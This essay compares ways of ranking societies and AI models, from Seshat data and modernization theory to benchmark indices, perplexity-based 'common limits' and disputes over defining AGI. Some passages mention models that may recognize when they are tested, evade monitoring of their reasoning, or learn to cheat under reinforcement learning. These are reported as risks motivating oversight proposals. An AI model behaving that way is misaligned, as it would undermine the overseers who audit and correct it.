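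Even so, Turchin and his colleagues deliberately sampled as many forms of organization as they could, and Seshat's wide range makes the correlations look stronger than they would among similar societies. Shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated in a group of toddlers and adults, but hardly at all among adults alone. The 77% figure shows that almost any of the measures can distinguish a village from an empire, but it is less informative about how to rank two empires.

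Researchers also disagreed about how to handle gaps in the data. About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were missing, and dropping every incomplete case would have discarded nearly half the data and left only one observation for Australia and Oceania. Turchin and his colleagues filled each gap with an estimate based on the society's other features plus a random error, and repeated the procedure 20 times. The share captured by the first component hardly varied. Tosh and colleagues thought researchers should estimate plausible ranges by hand. Currie, Turchin and their colleagues replied that guesses would introduce hidden assumptions. The predictions for whole regions are somewhat reassuring because they came from the 203 societies with complete records. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) used Seshat without filling the gaps, and placed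 societies on two scales, size and the capacity to process information.

Coding involves judgment even where records exist. Turchin and his colleagues admit this and published the reasons for their decisions so that others could challenge them. When experts disagreed, the procedure used each opinion equally often.

The 30 areas are also not fully independent. Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged goods, armies and scripts for thousands of years, so data from Southwest Asia can predict developments in Europe partly because of borrowing. Turchin and his colleagues spread their sample across the world to limit this problem, and they report that the first component still appears after they correct for related cases. The Americas remain the best test, and Shin and colleagues later found a difference there.

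### Different routes to the same score

Shin and colleagues showed how much a first component can miss by drawing points along a wave that runs from left to right. The first component ran along the wave's length and captured 98% of the variation, but the wave's rise and fall was entirely in the other 2%.

Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Seshat's second component, which captures about 6% of the variation and contrasts size with writing, texts and money. Among societies with low overall scores, size grows fastest. In a middle range, writing, texts and money catch up, and after that size again grows fastest. Shin and colleagues suggest that states struggle to grow past a certain size until they have better ways to store information. Nearly every area in Europe, Africa and Asia shows the catching-up phase, but the six American areas don't show it consistently. The Inca kept accounts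 on knotted cords, which may have substituted for writing much as German banks and the Russian state substituted for private capital.

The three phases somewhat resemble stages, but they are averages, and societies in the middle range vary the most. The evidence for sharply separate types is also weak. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) sorted 271 Seshat societies into two broad groups containing five smaller ones, and Turchin and his colleagues had also seen a gap between small and large societies. Shin and colleagues argue that the gap is probably an artefact of combining regional histories that begin at different dates and different levels of complexity. If they are right, societies can still be ranked from less to more complex, but any boundary between stages is chosen for convenience.

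A single society's score is a rough guide to its features. The first component accounts for about 64% of the variation in money, so estimates of a society's money based only on its overall score would still typically have errors 60% as large as those from guessing the average. Very different societies can also have similar scores. Upper Egypt around 3600 BC, centuries before the pharaohs, scores about the same as the Icelandic Commonwealth of AD 1000, which had a national assembly and no king.

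The correlations would look the same if writing allowed states to grow, if large states needed writing, or if war destroyed states that lacked either. Turchin and his colleagues favour competition between groups, especially war, as the explanation, but they leave this hypothesis for later work. The timing of changes gives better clues about cause. In Italy, people had writing and coins before Rome's expansion and kept them after its fall. Writing therefore didn't depend on an empire of that size, though it may have helped to build one.

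Turchin and his colleagues explicitly deny that more complex societies are better. None of their nine measures covers health, hunger or slavery, so two empires could have the same score even if people in one were far worse off.

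## Attempts to place AI models on a single scale

The comparability claim is easier to check for AI models than for societies. More than a sixth of the values in the Seshat databank were missing, and Turchin and his colleagues could not go back and collect them. AI researchers can give the same test to every model they have access to, repeat it, and change one condition at a time. So far the results are much the same as for societies, in that most of the differences between models' test scores lie along a single dimension, but researchers disagree about what it measures and what a given distance along it means.

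### One dominant dimension

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It uses principal component analysis, as Turchin and his colleagues did with societies. The first component captured about 80% of the variation in scores, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at general knowledge too. The first three components together captured about 97%.

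That 80% calls for the same caution as Seshat's 77%, because the sample ranged from small models that could barely do some of the tests to models trained with far more computing power. Results are less consistent across tests when models are similar in strength, which is why Claude Fable 5 could beat Claude Opus 5 at mathematics but lose to it at office work.

Other analysts have found several dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and three colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. Epoch AI found a second dimension and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it, being relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This looks like Galton's problem again. Models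 from one company share data and methods, and are often built from the same earlier model, so a dozen Claude models with the same strengths aren't independent cases.

A single scale is harder to defend when it includes people as well as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models and several tiers of human ability on one scale, but calls doing so "arguably quite objectionable". Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, and others are the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. The paper therefore tries four separate abilities instead. This mismatch complicates frameworks that define levels of AGI by comparison with people, because a scale that works well among AI models may still not show where "human level" is.

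### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models outgrow individual tests, so researchers who want to follow progress over many years have a practical reason to combine them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years.

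The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 such tests into one longer scale. Epoch AI took the method from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

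Suppose models X and Y score 27% and 73% on an easy test with *a* equal to 1. On this curve, X is one unit below the test's difficulty and Y is one unit above it, so Y leads X by two units. Y then scores 27% on a harder test with the same slope, and a newer model, Z, scores 50%. Z therefore leads Y by one unit and X by three, although X and Z never took the same test. The curve also predicts that Z would score about 88% on the easy test, which anyone with access to Z could check.

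Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult tests, and that a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Chess ratings are circular in the same way, but they work well enough because strong players mostly beat weak ones. The index likewise depends on the tests ranking models in mostly the same order. Otherwise, the calculation would still give each model a number, but that number would mean little.

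The index leaves out differences in how models rank from one test to another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly makes up for this by recalculating models' capabilities from one field's tests at a time, such as mathematics or software engineering, while keeping each test's estimated difficulty and slope. A model can rank differently in each field. The choice of tests also affects the general index. Turchin and his colleagues left out the Aranda's marriage rules, and a benchmark index is similarly likely to leave out work that is expensive to grade. Few standard tests involve designing a useful new evaluation, which METR found leading models did poorly.

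Critics argued in 2026 that even a sound ranking would leave AI capability with "no good y-axis", meaning no vertical scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements. The ECI's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen 13 and 15 or 0 and 1, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The spacing between models is a more serious problem. On the curve above, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%, but only because of the formula used. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and change the relative distances between models. In this respect the index resembles the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals without measuring the gaps between them, although the index's decimal places suggest equal units like those on a thermometer.

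The choice of scale can change the apparent history of AI. For largely the same leading models, ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards because they have doubled every few months. Fithian showed that equal multiples of human working time aren't equally hard for AI to achieve, so the time horizon isn't the natural scale. Test designers may also influence both curves. They write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they design tests could look like a change in how fast AI is improving.

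This argument is right about distances, and it makes claims such as "AI progress has doubled" hard to interpret. It matters less for rankings, which stay the same however the axis is stretched, and for predictions of test results. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at any value of the index, and those forecasts can be useful even if ten points don't mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

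### Perplexity and Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a scale that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to reason at length, use tools and answer helpfully. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining alone.

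Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A researcher gives the model some text it hasn't seen, notes the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

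If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the three terms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity would be 0.80. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e^*L*, or about 2.2 here, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The idea is plausible because predicting text well can require understanding it. For example, it is easier to guess the next line of an unfamiliar program if you know what the program is for. Prediction is also equivalent to compression, since a file that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

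OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Its published figures start with GPT-3.5 and are measured on internal code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. This change looks small on the log-perplexity scale, but it accompanied most of the progress since the first ChatGPT.

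In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one half. He does not know what the new capabilities will be, but he expects models to become harder to audit and better able to recognize when they are being tested. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating such models and challenging their safety cases by the time anyone first uses one.

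Pachocki's proposal for common limits is separate from this forecast. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. He does not propose 0.7 or any other figure for the first limit.

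*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models by release date and fitted two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

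The exact multiple is uncertain because there are only 13 models, and METR gets anything from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. What the change means for capability is also unclear, because neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changes trend at the same time. METR's researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a token and in how much they gain from producing many tokens in a row. Progress on the second could have raised test scores for years while perplexity hardly changed.

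OpenAI's history fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary reason for the sudden fall. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the model it released around March 2026 used two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow earlier progress was, and extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake. Loss also fell faster for Anthropic's models in 2026, but the change was smaller because the company's earlier progress had been steadier.

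### Tokens and characters

A common limit requires a measure that is comparable across companies, and log-perplexity per token isn't, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-character text equally well, each needing 0.5 bits per character, or 600 bits in total. (One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used above.) The first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average three.

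| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the whole text | 600 | 600 |
| Characters per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Bits per token | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Bits per character | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule that no model may go below 1.6 bits per token would make the second developer stop and let the first continue. Davidmanheim noticed that the proposal would treat Anthropic like the second developer, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Several OpenAI employees correctly replied that this is easy to adjust for. If both companies test their models on the same text and divide the total bits by the number of characters, the difference disappears.

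Without that correction, even rates of progress are hard to compare. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's reply, relays Anthropic's view that outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. But if both models in the table improved to 0.4 bits per character, the first model's score would fall by 0.4 bits per token and the second's by only 0.3. The percentage changes would match, as long as neither company changed its tokens in the meantime. OpenAI did change its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens raise the score per token, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026.

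Choosing the common text is harder than choosing the unit. OpenAI's models haven't trained on its private code, but nobody outside the company can use that code. Any text that all developers receive in advance could end up in their training data. One solution is to use text written after the models finished training. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for 19 models whose weights anyone can download, using web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection. Scores on the three agreed closely, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's graph reflects a growing emphasis on code in training. Individual sources agreed less well, so a limit based on one small sample could still be unfair to some models. For closed models, an outside tester would also need the developer to provide the pretrained model, which customers don't normally see.

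Even on a fair text, a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate than one with higher perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that this can happen because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 40% on every question, so it gets all ten wrong, and its log-perplexity is 0.92. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 0.01% on the tenth. It gets nine right, but its log-perplexity is slightly worse, at 0.93. Such extreme cases are probably rare among large models on ordinary text, but they matter if a company has a reason to make its model look worse than it is.

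Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either. Some text is unpredictable to any reader, however intelligent, so each text has a floor above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the difficulties of his proposal, along with comparison between companies, progress outside pretraining, and the lack of a link between perplexity and any particular dangerous ability. Nobody had predicted that OpenAI's models would begin solving open problems at 0.76, though OpenAI could identify that point afterward.

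### The replies

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's article show how much this matters by comparing OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal capability index. The index started as a copy of the ECI, but according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, Anthropic added so many tests of its own that the scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's public ones.

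| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for a single scale because it ranks first of the four models by loss but third by the index, and changing the units of either measure would not make the rankings match.

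Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He predicted each model's ECI score from its tokenizer-independent log-perplexity and its release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the best open models' improvement of 13.3 points a year. A cap would therefore slow progress by half at most. The figure could easily be different at the leading companies, since none of the 19 models came from them. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would also have a strong reason to spend more on the later stages.

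Kaplan's third drawback follows from that incentive. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make models less safe.

The second drawback he identifies is that developers can move the number by changing how they train or test a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an absurd but effective example. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero would never produce it and would have infinite perplexity on normal text, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might find it harder to judge a company that had switched to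 a training objective other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a suspicious model briefly to find out what it can really do.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, with reservations. Their group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the development of advanced AI and wants to slow it down. They analysed a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months, and concluded that it would be better than nothing but worse than some alternatives. They worry most about what they call overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the cap prevented companies from using, so a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up with the old trend very quickly. They would therefore limit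 research on pretraining methods too. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the cap would come too late.

They are less worried than Kaplan about comparing companies. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every leading company's models, and they point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

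Kaplan instead proposes using several measures at once. According to oaoage, they would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. The first measure has the same problems as any capability index. The other two are closer to what both companies say they fear, since Pachocki's milestone concerns monitoring and Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But they are harder to calculate than an average of logarithms, and a company reporting on itself would have more room for judgment. Kaplan's article, unlike Pachocki's, proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could check the figures.

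## Value judgements inside stages and levels

Ranking societies or AI models on a measure does not show that a high rank is good. That takes a judgement about what is worth having, which people often make without saying so. Stage theorists made it whenever they called one society "mature" and another "backward". From the late 1960s, several scholars asked where this vocabulary came from and whom it served, and critics of AGI have since asked similar questions about the word "intelligence".

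### The metaphor of growth

The American sociologist Robert Nisbet thought the problem came from comparing societies to living things. In *Social Change and History*, Nisbet (1969) pointed out that nobody has ever seen a civilization die. People see wars, migrations, new governments and long periods in which little changes. Words like "growth", "decay" and "development" are literally true of plants and animals but only metaphors when applied to societies.

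Nisbet considered metaphors indispensable, even in science, but saw a danger in treating features of the metaphor as facts about the world. An oak's growth comes from within the tree. It is gradual and irreversible, each stage produces the next, and it leads to a known end. Someone who says that a country is developing can assume all of this about the country without noticing. A review in the New York Review of Books singles out Nisbet's objection to the assumption that each stage must produce the next. The assumption of a known end introduces a value judgement, because it makes a country at an early stage look like an unfinished version of a country at a later one, just as a sapling is an unfinished oak.

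The metaphor also makes it easy to overlook outside causes. Nisbet's best example is a study of the Chinese family by the sociologist Marion Levy. The family's basic structure had lasted for some two thousand years and changed noticeably only in the late nineteenth century, when Western trade, technology and political power were reaching inland from the coast. Levy knew this but still attributed the change mainly to strains within the family. Those strains had existed all along, so they can't explain the timing. An account like Levy's can make a change that foreigners forced on a country look like the country growing up.

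Nineteenth-century writers couldn't watch one society pass through every stage, so they used what they called the Comparative Method. They arranged living peoples from simple to complex, added what historians and archaeologists knew about the past, mainly in the West, and merged the two into one sequence for all humanity. Nisbet illustrates this with a series on transport that starts with walking, ends with rockets, and includes carts and ships from many places and dates in between. No item in the series turned into the next, and like the frames of a film, they seem to show movement only because someone has put them in order.

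The writers who ranked peoples by stage also chose the final stage. They counted a people as advanced if it had industry, science, democracy and individual rights, and as primitive if it relied on kinship, religion and handicrafts. They then used the ranking as evidence that humanity was becoming more like Western Europe, and Nisbet called this reasoning circular. He added that they took the history of the West to show both how other societies would develop and how they should. His criticism applies to any ranking of living peoples presented as a history, but not to studies that date changes within a single region, as Peregrine and his colleagues did for eight regions.

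### Modern and Western

By the 1950s few scholars still wrote about savages and barbarians. American social scientists instead described how "traditional" societies become "modern", an approach known as modernization theory. Tipps (1973), in *Modernization Theory and the Comparative Study of Societies*, argued that the change was mostly in wording. Theorists drew the features of modernity from an idealized picture of Western, and especially American, society, and measured other countries by how closely they resembled it. One of them, Edward Shils, wrote that "modern" means "being Western without the onus of dependence on the West".

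"Traditional" meant little more than "not modern". Theorists hadn't based the category on study of the societies in it, so it contained peoples with almost nothing else in common. Tipps thought the descriptions of modernity read like "liberal utopias". In one, people prefer science to the sacred, choose their own associations and live under governments that answer to them. Marx, Max Weber and Émile Durkheim had been much more ambivalent about industrial society. Tipps attributed the later theorists' confidence to conditions in the United States after 1945. The country was rich and stable and was competing with the Soviet Union for influence over newly independent countries, and its government agencies and foundations were paying for research on those countries.

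Rostow identified his last stage, the age of high mass-consumption, with the cars, suburbs and household appliances that spread through the United States in the 1920s, before any other country had them in such numbers. One chart in his book sets the United States at 100% and measures other countries against it. Rostow had doubts about mass consumption, but his stages still clearly placed the United States furthest ahead.

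The theory reached American policy through Rostow himself. He advised Senator John F. Kennedy, joined the White House in 1961, and became Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser in 1966. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for a "Decade of Development" that would bring many poor countries to self-sustaining growth, which is what Rostow meant by take-off. The Alliance for Progress, an aid programme for Latin America that began the same year, aimed for at least 2.5% annual growth in income per head.

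Rostow also gave the growth metaphor a medical form, regarding communism as a disease that could strike a society during its transition. In a 1961 speech to soldiers at Fort Bragg, he called communists "scavengers of the modernization process". He later became one of the administration's firmest supporters of bombing North Vietnam. Nisbet observed that people who think of a society as sick tend to conclude that only drastic action can cure it. It is harder to show that the theory caused the policy, because the United States had strategic reasons to fight communism regardless of any theory of growth, and Tipps says only that officials found the idea of modernization congenial.

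Tipps illustrates the harm with an article about Vietnam by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. According to Tipps, Huntington suggested that forcing the rural population into cities was the answer to "wars of national liberation". Huntington protested when the linguist Noam Chomsky gave a similar account of the article. An analyst who regards urban life as the next stage may see moving villagers to cities as speeding up history. Tipps objected that the article presented the moral choices in such a policy as a matter of science.

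Tipps was also careful about how much this kind of criticism can prove. He wrote that a socialist theory of modernization was perfectly possible, and that any replacement would have biases of its own. Knowing why American scholars liked modernization theory doesn't establish that it is false, so to show that, Tipps turned to evidence such as its neglect of conquest, colonial rule and foreign trade.

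### Contemporaries and the waiting room

If living peoples represent earlier stages, then some people alive today belong to the past. Nederveen Pieterse notes in *Dilemmas of development discourse* (1991) that evolutionary theorists saw these peoples as "contemporary ancestors". The anthropologist Johannes Fabian wrote *Time and the Other* (1983) about this habit, which he named the denial of coevalness ("coeval" means "of the same time"). In a passage that Sinclair quotes, Fabian defines it as a persistent tendency to place the people anthropologists study in a time other than the anthropologist's own present.

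Suppose a researcher spends a year questioning and arguing with herders, then describes their way of life as Neolithic. The herders' customs have as long a history as the researcher's. By calling them Neolithic, the researcher treats living people, who can dispute the book, as relics. Sinclair objects that Fabian isolated anthropology from the other sciences of its time and so gave a misleading account of the discipline's origins. This objection does more damage to Fabian's explanation of why researchers describe living people as belonging to the past than to the evidence that they do so.

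Fabian's remedy was to write about other peoples as contemporaries. But in *The creation of coevalness and the danger of homochronism*, the anthropologist Kevin Birth warns that writers who do this may fit everyone into the calendar of academic history and ignore how the people they describe understand time.

In *Provincializing Europe*, Dipesh Chakrabarty (2000), a historian of South Asia, shows how the same habit worked as a political argument. He describes history as a "waiting room" to which European thinkers had sent Indians and Africans. John Stuart Mill, for instance, considered self-government the best form of rule but thought that Indians weren't yet civilized enough for it. An official who took this view could postpone Indian self-government without denying that Indians should have it, and the British would decide when the wait was over.

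The novelist Amit Chaudhuri, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, remembered a poster at his school in Bombay that made evolution look like a runner setting off in a race. India's leaders chose not to follow the prescribed order of stages. Mill had thought people should learn to read before they voted, but independent India gave the vote to all adults and held its first general election in 1951–52, when fewer than one Indian in five could read.

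Chakrabarty considers European thought, including the ideas of citizenship and human rights, both indispensable and inadequate for understanding other places. Most anticolonial leaders did not reject what stage theorists put at the top of the scale. India's government, for example, planned steelworks and dams. Parents in every country want their children to survive. The criticism is therefore strongest against people who decide for others what to aim at and how long to wait, and much weaker against anyone who counts infant deaths and hopes the number will fall.

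In 2016 the World Bank took a small step in this direction. It stopped dividing countries into "developing" and "developed" in its main statistical publication, the *World Development Indicators*. The old category had put Malawi together with Malaysia, where average income was more than twenty times as high. The Bank kept its four income groups and the published cut-offs between them, so it still ranks countries. But a reader can see that the ranking is by income and can look elsewhere for health or freedom. (The title still contains the word "development".)

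### Choices inside a definition of AGI

Levels of AGI classify AI systems rather than peoples, and they haven't been used to deny anyone self-government. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that defining AGI still requires decisions about what is worth having. The paper starts from what philosophers call a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is an example, and so is "intelligent", because calling behaviour intelligent is partly approving of it. A test of intelligence therefore depends on someone's view of which behaviour is good.

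Some definitions of AGI depend on economic value. OpenAI's charter defines it by "economically valuable work", so caring for an elderly parent unpaid would seem to count for less than doing it for a wage. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed asking whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson preferred to ask what fraction of ordinary human jobs machines could do acceptably. A superb trading program could pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test and score close to zero on Nilsson's.

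The choice of tasks matters just as much. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their grid, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find puzzling, since such tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A chatbot can rank high on the grid and fail Wozniak's test. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they acknowledged that the models made arithmetic and factual errors. This implied that arithmetic and accuracy were among the less important parts, but they didn't explain why.

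Choosing which people to compare machines with is a value judgement too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that not everyone is good at a wide range of things, so a "generally intelligent" person is partly an ideal. The standard can also be a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared machines with the combined intelligence of firms, research communities and all of humanity. Someone who adopts that standard might build AI to work within a team, and would have less reason to aim to build a machine that can replace a team member.

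Even a modest aim involves value judgements. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one scale can be best for all three. For example, a scale for assessing risk might weight hacking heavily, though skill at hacking is weak evidence of a system's generality. Morris and colleagues also rejected Suleyman's money-making test partly because it might encourage unsafe systems. That reason is sensible, but it shows that they wanted more from a definition than clear communication.

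*Unsocial Intelligence* is more convincing about the existence of these choices than about their effects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions influence which research gets funded, and their evidence includes one researcher's remark that he knew of no grants in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. A lack of such grants could have many causes other than a definition of AGI.

### A path with one destination

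Morris and colleagues put "the path to AGI" in their title, and the phrase is now common among AI companies. It implies that AGI is the destination, so an improvement counts as progress only if it brings a system closer to AGI. If AlphaFold became far better at predicting the shapes of proteins but still did nothing else, it would be no further along this path, though medicine might gain more from it than from a better chatbot. The same is true of research that makes an existing model easier for people to monitor.

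The researchers who first rallied around the term "artificial general intelligence" felt in the early 2000s that AI had become too narrow and timid. They wanted to give the field a goal and revive its original ambition, so they made the term the title of a book. One of them, Ben Goertzel, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He expected machines to pass it. AGI is therefore not a natural stopping place, even for someone who wants ever more capable machines.

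Nisbet's objection applies only partly here. He complained that stage theorists credited history with a purpose, although no one had planned it. AI companies do have purposes, and "the path to AGI" can accurately describe what OpenAI intends to do. The phrase becomes misleading when people mistake one company's plan for the direction of the whole technology, because they may then stop asking whether other kinds of AI would serve them better.

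### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached a great deal of money to the label. According to Huxiu, Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023, and OpenAI had insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. The clause served the charter's promise that AGI would benefit everyone, since a technology of such importance might not do so under one company's control. It also gave both companies a stake in a word that the contract reportedly left undefined. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have freed itself from a costly obligation at Microsoft's expense. (If the label had triggered expensive safety duties, OpenAI would have had a reason to delay.)

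The companies reportedly added a second trigger in 2023, a system that could generate profits of around $100 billion. An accountant can apply this more easily than the charter's definition, but it measures profit, which depends on competition and costs as well as on what a system can do. If two companies had equally capable systems, but one had no rivals and charged high prices while the other competed with models that were free to download, only the first might ever reach $100 billion. Under this trigger, a price war would make AGI more distant and cheaper chips would bring it closer, even if the systems' capabilities stayed the same.

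The expert panel of October 2025 dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest but couldn't remove the value judgement, since experts also need a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition and procedure still stood. Two months later they replaced the triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, regardless of any claims about AGI. The companies are much less likely to disagree about a date than about whether a machine is generally intelligent. Huxiu declines to infer a motive for the change, since companies have many commercial reasons to change a contract.

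### "AGI has arrived"

By September 2026, declaring AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. When one asked whether this was an official declaration, Huxiu reports, he answered that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, idea. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived".

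AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had something to gain, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips such models run on. That doesn't make them wrong, but because they named no test, no result could have disproved their claims.

Others at OpenAI gave different answers at about the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said a week earlier that the company wasn't quite there but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he'd be willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had come 80% of the way to AGI. Chen's answer is the most precise and perhaps the hardest to interpret, because a percentage requires a known total distance and OpenAI's published definitions don't give one.

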